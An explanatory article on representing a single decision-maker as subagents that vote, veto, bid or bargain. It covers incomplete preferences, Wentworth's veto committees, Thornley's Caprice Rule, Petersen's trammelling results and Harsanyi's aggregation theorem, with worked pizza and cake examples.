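# Modelling one agent as a coalition or market of subagents

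## What it means to describe one agent as many

A subagent is a part of an agent that has its own aims, beliefs or way of acting. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use subagents to describe a single decision-maker as a group whose members may disagree. The decision-maker can be a person torn between finishing a report and going to bed, a company whose sales and legal departments want different contracts, or a neural network in which training has produced several competing goals. A decision-maker described this way is a composite agent, and its choices result from how its subagents vote, bargain, bid or otherwise interact.

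The idea goes back at least to Plato. In Book 4 of the *Republic*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, Socrates argues that one thing cannot desire and reject the same object at the same time and in the same part of itself. A thirsty person who wants to drink, but on reflection refrains, does both. Socrates concludes that the soul has parts, and he distinguishes reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and ambition. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave the idea a computational form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its *Prologue* proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself", whose connections produce intelligence.

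### Preferences and utility

An agent is something that chooses among options according to what it wants and believes, as a chess player does when she picks the move most likely to win. A preference ranks one option against another, such as tea over coffee. Theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B and read as "A is at least as good as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of preference logic derives the other relations from this one. An agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold.

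Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B (A ≽ B), B at least as good as A (B ≽ A), or both. They are incomplete when neither relation holds for some pair, as when someone cannot rank a job abroad against a job near her parents. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between the two jobs would take the one abroad if its salary rose slightly, but someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to after the raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists do require that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

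A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices can be described as maximising that number. For the tea drinker, it could assign 2 to tea and 1 to coffee. Under uncertainty, the size of the gaps between the numbers matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. For example, suppose walking gives a commuter a certain utility of 4, while the bus gives her 10 if it comes on time and 0 otherwise. If the bus is on time half the days, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she waits for the bus if she maximises expected utility.

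An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no party could do better without another doing worse. When two flatmates divide a cake they both like, any split that wastes none of it is Pareto-optimal, including one that gives the whole cake to one of them.

None of this requires the commuter to have numbers in her head. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, representation theorems show only that an agent whose preferences meet certain constraints "can be represented as" having numerical beliefs and desires. The entry says most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices, while the rival view identifies it with the disposition to choose. There is a similar disagreement about whether subagents cause what an agent does or are a way of describing it.

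### What counts as a subagent

Writers use the word "subagent" for a component with aims of its own, for a module that has a function but no aims, and for a separate agent that another agent creates. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of its own environment, gives an example that helps to separate these uses. A system that designs houses has to work out the stairs. It could contain a component that cares about stairs and would push for more of them at the expense of the house. It could instead search over ways of making stairs, with no component that cares how many there are. Or, to extend the example, it could build a robot carpenter to do the job. Software engineers often use "subagent" in something like this last sense, for a language model that another language model starts up to handle part of a task. Below, "subagent"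 means only a component with aims of its own.

Minsky uses the word "agent" for modules that perform particular tasks. In *The World of Blocks*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, a child's tower-building skill belongs to an agent called Builder, which relies on simpler agents such as Find and Get. Find locates a block but doesn't have the goal of building a tower. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later commentary, adds that the comparison with a human society is only a starting point, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialised. But Minsky also allows larger assemblies of agents to have goals. According to his *Glossary and Bibliography*, an assembly has a goal if it contains a description of some desired state and its actions tend to make the present state more like that description. This definition doesn't presuppose a person who holds the goal, so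 a person's many assemblies may have different goals without the person being aware of them.

Minsky's test is so weak that a thermostat comes close to passing it. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of informal notes, reports a much stricter test suggested by the researcher Richard Ngo, under which a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its position in the wider world. A bodily drive towards sleep would pass Minsky's test and probably fail Ngo's. The formal models mostly use a standard between the two, requiring a part to have its own ranking of outcomes or its own policy, without specifying how much it understands.

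Readers of Plato have also long disputed how much a part may understand. Singpurwalla (2010), in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, sets out the case for reading reason, spirit and appetite as three agents. On this reading, each has a characteristic goal, they try to persuade one another, and appetite wants money because it buys other things appetite wants. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, likewise argues that appetite can reason from ends to means. The main objection is that this leads to a regress. Plato introduces the parts to explain conflict within a person, but a part with its own overall aim, calculations and particular desires could also be in conflict with itself, and would then need parts of its own. Singpurwalla prefers to treat the parts as different sources of judgment, with reason judging by calculation, and spirit and appetite by how things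 look or feel.

The regress is a problem only if each part is as complicated as the whole. Minsky avoids it by stipulating that any agent that has to do something complicated is replaced with a group of agents that do simpler things, until nothing intelligent remains at the bottom. A subagent that only ranks sleep above work has no internal conflict to explain. So subagents, if they exist, are simpler than the agent they belong to and are themselves made of modules without aims.

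The whole has to qualify as an agent as well. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has called for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* restricts the term to systems in which it is useful to treat both layers as agents. A company often meets that condition, but a crowd in a shopping mall does not. In a toy case from a reader's reply to Kulveit, two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each player's choice makes sense on its own, since a player who expects the other to outguess any fixed call does best by tossing. As a pair, however, they produce each of the four combinations of heads and tails a quarter of the time. No utility function over the four combinations makes that mixture the single best option, because its expected utility is the average of the four utilities and cannot exceed the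 largest of them. Their joint behaviour therefore gives no sign that the pair is itself an agent, although each player is one.

### One conflict under different rules

In *The Conservative Self*, Minsky describes getting bored and sleepy while working on a problem, until he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. An angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while, even though that sort of problem had never interested Challenger. In his section on *Emotion*, Minsky redescribes the episode as an agent called Work using Anger to subdue Sleep.

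The conflict is easier to study with numbers and without Anger. Suppose a work subagent values working at 6 and sleeping at 0, while a sleep subagent values sleeping at 5 and working at 0. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because switching from either one to the other makes one subagent worse off. Pareto-optimality therefore doesn't determine which outcome the agent chooses, and the choice depends on the rule that connects the subagents.

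If the rule is to add up utilities, working scores 6 + 0 = 6 and sleeping scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the person works. If the rule is unanimous consent, with sleep as the default, both subagents must agree before the person works. The sleep subagent would lose 5 by agreeing, so it refuses and the person sleeps. If the rule is an auction for control, each subagent bids up to what the outcome is worth to it, but no more than the money it holds. If both have enough money, the work subagent wins, 6 against 5. If the work subagent has spent all its money on earlier auctions, it can't bid, and the person sleeps.

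The sum assumes that the two subagents' numbers share a scale. Doubling all of the sleep subagent's utilities would not change any choice it would make alone, but it would raise the total for sleeping to 10, and the person would go to bed. The person would also go to bed if the sleep subagent had a bargaining weight above 1.2, where the weight is a number that multiplies its utilities before they are added. Such rescaling does not affect unanimous consent, which uses only the order in which each subagent ranks the outcomes.

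Minsky points out in *Components and Connections* that nobody could predict what Builder does from a list of its parts without also knowing which agents work for which. Similarly, knowing everything that each subagent wants is not enough to predict what the whole agent will choose.

### Behaviour and mechanism

An observer who sees only that the person went to bed can't tell which model is right. Unanimous consent explains the choice, and so does an auction in which the work subagent has no money to bid. A weighted sum also explains it, since a weight of 1.5 on the sleep subagent gives sleeping a score of 7.5 against 6 for working. So does a single agent that assigns 7.5 to sleeping and 6 to working. The problem of identification is to work out from evidence which subagents exist, what they want and how much each counts.

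More observations help if the circumstances vary in the right way. The table shows the choice under each account in the original situation, after the default changes from sleeping to working, and after the work subagent is given money.

| Account of the agent | Original situation | Default becomes working | Work subagent receives money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | sleep | work | sleep |
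| Auction, work subagent has no money | sleep | sleep | work |
| Weighted sum, weight 1.5 on sleep | sleep | sleep | sleep |
| One agent, sleeping 7.5 and working 6 | sleep | sleep | sleep |

The changes distinguish the veto and the auction from the other accounts. They don't distinguish the weighted sum from the single agent, and no further choice between working and sleeping could, because those two accounts assign the same totals. The single-agent account can also accommodate the veto if "sleeping when sleep was the default" and "sleeping when work was the default" are treated as different outcomes with different utilities, but this makes the description longer and doesn't help predict what the agent will do when circumstances next change.

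A behavioural decomposition is a set of subagents and a rule that together reproduce what the agent does. Someone who offers a mechanistic decomposition also claims that the subagents correspond to separate processes inside the agent, and that those processes interact as the rule describes. Minsky illustrates the difference with Builder. He writes that an onlooker would have the impression that Builder knows how to build towers, while someone looking inside would find only switches that turn one another on and off. He regards both views as legitimate for different purposes: a driver can treat the steering wheel as a device for changing direction, but when the steering fails someone has to know about the shaft and the gear. To explain how speech comes about, though, he thinks it better to speculate about the processes that produce it than merely to describe its outward regularities.

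Ancient philosophers disagreed about whether inner conflict shows that the mind has parts. Plato argued that it does, because a thirsty person can desire to drink and be averse to drinking at the same time. The Stoics accepted that people seem to struggle with themselves, but held that the adult mind has no parts. In Plutarch's report of their view, a single reason turns first one way and then the other, too quickly for anyone to notice. Both theories fit the thirsty person's experience, since that person's own testimony cannot establish that the desire and the aversion are simultaneous. Choosing between the theories would require observing the mind at a finer grain than introspection allows.

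A theorem can show which patterns of choice a given arrangement of subagents can produce. For instance, adding the subagents' utilities can never produce a cycle in which the agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but majority voting among three subagents can. A stable cycle therefore counts against the additive model. If a theorem proves that two arrangements always produce the same choices, no behavioural test can distinguish them. But no theorem can establish that a particular brain or neural network contains the parts it describes.

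An engineer who builds a system from subagents knows what its parts are. She can test whether subagents under a given rule produce competent behaviour at all, and whether a proposed method for identifying subagents recovers the ones she installed. Success would not show that evolution or training produced the same design.

The remaining evidence comes from observing the agent itself and, above all, from intervening on its internals. If the tired worker really contains two subagents, suppressing the one that favours sleep should remove the desire for sleep and leave the value of working at 6. If every intervention that weakens the desire for sleep also changes the value of working, the two subagents may still summarise the person's choices, but the case for treating them as separate mechanisms is weak. To run such tests, the investigator must know where in the agent to intervene, which is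 often the hardest part in a brain or a large neural network.

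## Incomplete preferences represented as a committee with vetoes

A utility function ranks every pair of options, so it can't describe an agent with incomplete preferences without adding rankings that the agent doesn't have. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed representing such an agent as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and any member can veto a change. In 2023, Wentworth argued that the members would do better to give up some of their vetoes, after which the committee would behave like a single utility maximiser. Whether this follows depends partly on whether the members are separate parties or just a way of writing the preferences down.

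### How the committee works

A common argument for utility functions is that agents without them can be exploited. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a small fee for each swap until she is back where she started, with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Wentworth observes that this argument rules out cyclic preferences but not incomplete ones. His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. Unlike an indifferent agent, it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, so a trader can't take its money by offering those swaps.

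We can still number the pizzas so that the agent never prefers a lower-numbered pizza to a higher-numbered one: cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both toppings 3. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom works equally well, and either numbering implies a preference between the two toppings that the agent doesn't have.

One committee member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushroom, while the other wants mushroom and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee accepts any swap that makes neither member worse off, so it will move from cheese to either topping, and from one topping to both. The pepperoni member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

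A committee of this kind exists for any transitive, acyclic preferences over finitely many options. For each unranked pair, the options can be numbered so that the first of the pair is higher, or so that the second is higher, without contradicting any of the agent's preferences. The committee has one member for each of these numberings. The members all agree wherever the agent has a preference, and for every unranked pair two of them disagree and block a move in either direction.

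Such a committee is usually larger than necessary. The smallest number of members that can represent the preferences is called their order dimension, which is two for the pizzas above. Suppose we add olives, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. Pepperoni alone and mushroom with olives are unranked, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher in order to veto a swap from it to mushroom with olives. That member can't also rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives. If it did, it would rank pepperoni above mushroom with olives, mushroom with olives at least as high as mushroom, mushroom above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni, so pepperoni would rank above itself. The same argument applies to any two toppings, so each topping needs its own member and the order dimension is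 three. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

Wentworth suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee. He also bet that a full brain scan would show something closer to several optimisers negotiating than to a single one. The theorem gives this bet little support, because it covers any finite acyclic preferences, whatever produced them. Someone may refuse both swaps, for example, because she lacks information about the toppings or can't be bothered to compare them. Unanimity also looks too strict for people, who often act against some of their own wishes. In the comments on the article, one reader proposed counting only subagents strong enough to block the decision at hand.

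### Hidden state and the missing representative agent

Some agents' preferences depend on how they reached their current situation. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but the reverse if she came from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states that look the same from outside, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". No move leads directly from one to the other, so she can have no preference between them. This turns her path-dependent preferences over cities into incomplete preferences over a longer list of states, and the committee theorem applies again.

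An investigator can always add states like this, so the method accommodates almost any dependence on history. It explains more when the investigator can identify the hidden state, which in a market is the distribution of wealth. Suppose Alice spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and one third on mushrooms, Bob does the opposite, and each item costs $1. If Alice has $60 and Bob has $30, they buy 50 peppers and 40 mushrooms. If Alice has $30 and Bob has $60, they buy 40 peppers and 50 mushrooms. Prices and total spending are the same in both cases, so a representative agent, meaning a single utility maximiser whose choices match the market's, would buy the same basket both times unless it was indifferent between the two. The market never moves directly from one distribution to the other, because neither trader will give the other money for nothing.

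Economists have long known of this problem. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, recount a result that W. M. Gorman published in 1953. A single demand function can represent a whole population, however income is distributed, only if, for each good, everyone's spending rises with income in a straight line of the same slope. Alice and Bob fail this condition because Alice would spend 67 cents of an extra dollar on peppers and Bob would spend 33.

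Jackson and Yariv prove something different. They describe each person by a function V(x; a), where x is what the person receives and a is a trait such as risk aversion or patience. They then ask when a weighted average of people's utilities equals the utility that one further person of the same type would get from the average allocation:

λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

The weights λ sum to one, and ā is the representative's trait. When people consume separately, the equation holds for all allocations only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), which means that utility is linear in consumption and the trait only adds a constant. When everyone shares the same x, as with a public park, V must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x). Hardly any utility functions economists use meet either condition.

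One of Jackson and Yariv's examples concerns people with constant relative risk aversion, whose attitude to gambling a given percentage of what they have doesn't depend on how much they have. Two such people, with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75, share a reward, and their utilities are weighted equally. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the sum of their utilities has a coefficient of 0.5 when the reward is 1 and 0.35 when it is 16, so the pair's risk aversion varies with the size of the reward even though neither person's does.

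That sum is still a utility function, however. Jackson and Yariv note that when consumption is shared, a representative does exist if any concave function may count as one. Their theorem therefore shows that a group can't in general be treated as another individual of the same kind, but not that the group has no utility function. Wentworth's stronger claim about markets depends on shifts in wealth, and Gorman's result is closer to that claim.

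### Sets of utility functions over lotteries

Wentworth's theorem leaves out uncertainty, and he called its extension to uncertain outcomes a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved the part of it that concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

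p ≽ q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

The theorem assumes that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does. The representation it provides is called an expected multi-utility representation. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) compares an agent with such a representation to a coalition of individuals who respect the Pareto rule, which amounts to a veto committee whose members weigh risks. The coalition may need infinitely many members even when there are finitely many prizes.

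The theorem describes which lotteries the agent ranks, but not what it does when it must choose between two it doesn't rank. Wentworth assumes the agent keeps what it has. Evren mentions models in which the agent chooses with some randomness or falls back on a secondary criterion. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that has to form its own probabilities, but a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley represents some such agents by a set of pairs, each made up of one assignment of probabilities and one of desirabilities.

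A committee of expected utility maximisers can accept a gamble in exchange for what it has, even though it would refuse each of the gamble's possible outcomes if offered them for certain. Suppose one member counts slices of pepperoni pizza and the other counts slices of mushroom. The committee has one slice of each, so each member's utility is 1. The mushroom member would veto a trade for three slices of pepperoni, which would leave it with 0, and the pepperoni member would veto a trade for three slices of mushroom for the same reason. But if a coin toss decides which three slices they get, both members expect 1.5 and accept.

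In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) regards this as a defect. Under his Negative Dominance axiom, anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that, on a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this axiom and Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change how they rank. Lederman would give up Independence, which Dubra and colleagues need for their representation. If he is right, a set of expected utility maximisers is the wrong model of a person who can't compare pepperoni with mushroom, however well it fits her choices when no chance is involved. Evren keeps the committee's preference for the coin toss. He proposes only that an agent offered all three options at once should not choose the one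 that the coin toss beats.

### What the preferences leave open about the members

Neither representation identifies a unique committee. Suppose an agent won't swap any of anchovy, mushroom and pepperoni for another. One member could rank them in that order and the other in reverse. But the committee would veto the same swaps if one member ranked them mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and the other ranked them in reverse. Any ranking paired with its reverse gives the same vetoes, so we can't tell from the agent's choices whether some part of it likes anchovy best.

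The preferences also don't determine the members' utilities uniquely, since rescaling one member's utilities never changes a veto, even over lotteries. They don't determine the committee's size either, because a new member whose utility is a positively weighted sum of the existing members' utilities never objects to anything they all accept.

The preferences determine the largest possible committee, which contains every utility function that never contradicts them. Dubra and colleagues describe their representing set as unique "in a well-defined sense". In effect, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences when they expand to the same largest committee.

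The largest committee that represents an agent's preferences can be much larger than the smallest. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no ranking between anchovy and either of them. A committee of two is enough, with one member ranking anchovy first and the other ranking it last. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, follows Bradley in including every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. That gives five members here, since anchovy can come first, tie with pepperoni, fall between the two, tie with mushroom or come last.

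The order dimension therefore sets a minimum number of members for a committee with vetoes. It doesn't measure how many parts an agent has, and it sets no minimum if the parts interact by some other rule. Attempts to recover a person's several selves from choice data have to add assumptions for the same reason.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth changed his mind after an argument with Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes passes up gains that its own members want. They imagine themselves ordering a pizza together, with these utilities:

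| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the example, they receive three offers, each to exchange their current pizza for one chosen at random. If they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John vetoes it because he would drop from 2 to 1. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it because he would drop from 3 to 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the vetoes prevent them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

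The gaps can't be indifference, because mushroom would then equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, which contradicts the shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if some option B is preferred to A while a third option C is ranked against neither. If no such trio exists, options that are unranked against the same thing are also unranked against each other. All the options can then be sorted into levels, and numbering the levels gives a utility function.

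The proposed remedy is a contract that the pair sign before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David promises not to veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. The pair's preferences are then complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether they both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 10 of 100 evenings they would have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and on another 40 they would have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Under the contract they end up with 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 30 fewer anchovy and 40 more pepperoni. John gains 70 in total utility, but David loses 20, so he wouldn't sign.

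Wentworth and Lorell solve this by using a random draw to determine, as soon as John and David sign, whether each promise takes effect. If John's promise always takes effect and David's does with probability one quarter, they can expect to gain 10 anchovy pizzas through the first kind of exchange and lose 10 through the second. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, while 10 mushroom pizzas become 10 pepperoni, and each man gains 10.

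Suitable probabilities exist in general because the expected amount of anchovy changes continuously with each of them. If it rises when both promises are certain, the pair can lower the probability of John's promise until it no longer rises. If it falls, they can lower the probability of David's. In the example, David keeps his veto in three draws out of four. Anchovy and pepperoni are still unranked in those draws, but both are above mushroom, so a utility function can assign them the same value, and the pair looks like a utility maximiser after every draw.

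The argument needs several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell set out themselves. John and David must refuse every immediate loss when they trade, yet look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might do the looking ahead, by shaping the preferences of a short-sighted agent before it trades. The two men must also agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that suit both, although they might be able to bet with each other or buy insurance. Finally, the contract must be binding, because David would be better off breaking his promise once they have anchovy.

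The relevant offers must also have some chance of being made, and one reader gave a case in which they don't. John and David each want to live, and a world where only John survives is unranked against one where only David does. A contract might call for moving from one world to the other and then to a better version of the first, but those trades can't be offered because they would require bringing the dead back to life.

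Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. They argue that if a market has no representative agent, its traders are passing up gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging contracts that capture those gains. They ask why economists who deny that markets have representative agents aren't rich yet. One answer is that contracts cost money to write and enforce, so some gains aren't worth pursuing. Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't conflict with the argument, because the utility function a market acquired through contracts wouldn't have to resemble those of its traders.

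### Choosing without vetoes

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that refusing every immediate loss is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. Under Thornley's rule, the agent avoids a sequence of trades if another available sequence would lead to an outcome that is at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

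Suppose an agent with David's and John's utility functions has mushroom and knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom on both functions, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom, and the agent takes the anchovy. It may then stop or go on to pepperoni, because neither anchovy nor pepperoni scores higher than the other on both functions. The agent avoids the loss without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

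If John is a separate party with a veto, following the rule could make him worse off, because stopping at anchovy would leave him with 1 instead of 2. He would agree to the first exchange only if the chance of continuing to pepperoni were at least one half, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A real committee would therefore still have to strike a bargain, which a single agent with two utility functions would not need to do.

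Wentworth objected that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can treat the first trade as a lottery over what may follow. For example, suppose the agent has a 40% chance of being offered pepperoni, which it would accept. Taking the anchovy then has an expected value of 2.6 on David's function and 1.8 on John's, while keeping the mushroom has a value of 1 on David's and 2 on John's. Neither choice is better on both functions, so the rule permits either.

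Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences is itself under no pressure to become a utility maximiser, whether or not it foresees later trades. If it foresees them, it can follow the Caprice Rule and lose nothing. If it doesn't, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent might complete the agent's preferences, but the designer might also choose to leave them incomplete.

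He adds that even the designer may gain nothing by making the agent always pick the same one of two unranked options, A and B. Let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of each. In one money pump, an agent that picks B can later exchange it for A+. In the other, an agent that picks A can later exchange it for B+. The designer expects each with probability 0.5. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses an improved version of its own choice with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, including 0 and 1.

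A different commitment would help, however. Suppose the agent picks A and B equally often and then keeps its first choice. The designer could instead make it trade B for A+ and A for B+. It would then get A, A+, B and B+ a quarter of the time each, which is an improvement according to all of its utility functions. Its new preferences also fit a single utility function, with A and B on one level and A+ and B+ on a higher one. Thornley's example shows that ranking A against B may be useless, but it does not refute Wentworth and Lorell's claim about short-sighted agents.

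Another reply to Thornley was that the Caprice Rule still completes an agent's preferences, only more slowly. An agent that gives up pepperoni for anchovy can't later exchange the anchovy for mushroom, because it would end up with something worse than the pepperoni it turned down. From then on it acts as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Thornley agreed that past choices restrict later ones in this way, but thought the preferences would become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen.

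### Whether the gaps last

Petersen proved theorems that support Thornley's side of the argument. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that was not strictly beaten by another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that plans ahead with this rule is invulnerable, including under uncertainty, if it reasons backwards from the end of its decision problem, however large the problem is. This refutes the general claim that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid dominated strategies.

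Petersen also asks whether repeated choices gradually remove the gaps in an agent's preferences, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that they don't if the agent knows the structure of its decision problem. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but both plans were acceptable when it set out.

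Some trammelling can occur if options the agent had never considered keep appearing, but Petersen proves a limit to it. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as holidays and cars, with everything ranked inside a class and nothing ranked across classes. Then the agent's choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes. The limit doesn't apply directly to the pizza example, where the committee ranks sausage against both mushroom and anchovy but doesn't rank mushroom against anchovy.

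Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent completes its preferences all at once, at the start, by arbitrarily picking a plan and then acting as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. A result of Evren's lends this some support. For the preferences he studies, if the agent can also choose any random mixture of the available lotteries, a lottery is undominated exactly when it maximises the expected value of some single utility function in the representing set. So for any single undominated plan that such an agent carries out, there is a utility maximiser that would have done the same.

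Petersen answered that the gap in the agent's preferences shows up when it makes a fresh choice. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may pick A+ or B. A utility maximiser could do the same if it were indifferent between A+ and B. But if that maximiser were offered A+, B and B+, it would have to pick B+, which is better than B and therefore better than A+. Petersen's agent may still pick A+. The test distinguishes incomplete preferences from any single fixed utility function, but not from an agent that adopts one of several utility functions at random before each decision, which resembles the Stoic account of inner conflict.

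The dispute matters to proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown, because Thornley's relies on an agent with no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

None of this affects Wentworth's theorem that finite acyclic preferences can be represented as a committee with vetoes. He withdrew only the claim that such a committee gives nothing up, and Thornley agrees that short-sighted vetoes leave the committee worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's argument holds for members who veto every immediate loss, share the same beliefs and can bind themselves in advance, but not for a single agent that looks ahead and has a suitable rule for choosing between unranked options.

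Petersen stresses that his results don't involve subagents. He distinguishes an agent whose preferences happen to be incomplete from one built out of several parties, and sees collusion between the parties as the main obstacle to keeping the second agent's preferences incomplete. Another participant in the discussion replied that a single agent could notice that its preferences split into separate rankings and trade them off against one another, as a committee would. But the agent would need a reason to do so, and one that already picks undominated plans gains nothing by it. Two real subagents would have such a reason whenever their vetoes made both of them worse off.

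## Coalitions that bargain over a joint decision rule

Subagents that give up their vetoes can instead agree in advance on a decision rule for the composite agent to follow. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the group is itself an expected utility maximiser and goes along with its members whenever they all agree, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Much of the later work on coalitions aims to avoid some consequence of this theorem.

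### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about ethics, but his mathematics applies to any group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the assumptions and give an unusually plain proof. Each member's preferences over lotteries must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, Independence, and continuity, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. The group's own preferences must satisfy the same axioms. A further assumption, Ex-Ante Pareto, connects the group to its members. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group does too. It follows that, for some positive weights w,

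U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof uses Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The proof compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

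Ann is indifferent between the two gambles because both give her an even chance of an apple or a coconut. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the group must be too. Since the group maximises expected utility, its utility for pleasing both people must equal its utility for pleasing only Ann plus its utility for pleasing only Bob. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, the group must rank lotteries over Ann's fruit as she does, so pleasing only Ann is worth wa, where w is the group's utility for giving her a banana and him a coconut. Pleasing only Bob is worth vs for a similar constant v. The group's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is therefore wa + vs.

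Someone who cares about equality might reject the group's indifference between the two gambles, because the second always leaves one person with a coconut while the other is happy. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, that concern can affect the group's preferences only if Ann or Bob shares it.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Halving all of Ann's utilities and doubling her weight changes none of the group's choices, so an observer who knows that the group adds up utilities still can't learn from its choices how much Ann counts. The observer would need some independent way to set the scale of her utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies that different people's utilities are comparable.

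### Dividing a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much of it they get. If Alice gets a share x and has weight w, the weighted sum is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

The sum is largest when Alice gets the whole cake if w is above one half, and when Bob does if w is below one half. If w is one half, every division scores the same, so the merged agent has no reason to prefer an even split to giving Alice everything. Richard Ngo uses this case to argue that a merged utility function is too inflexible for subagents who want a compromise.

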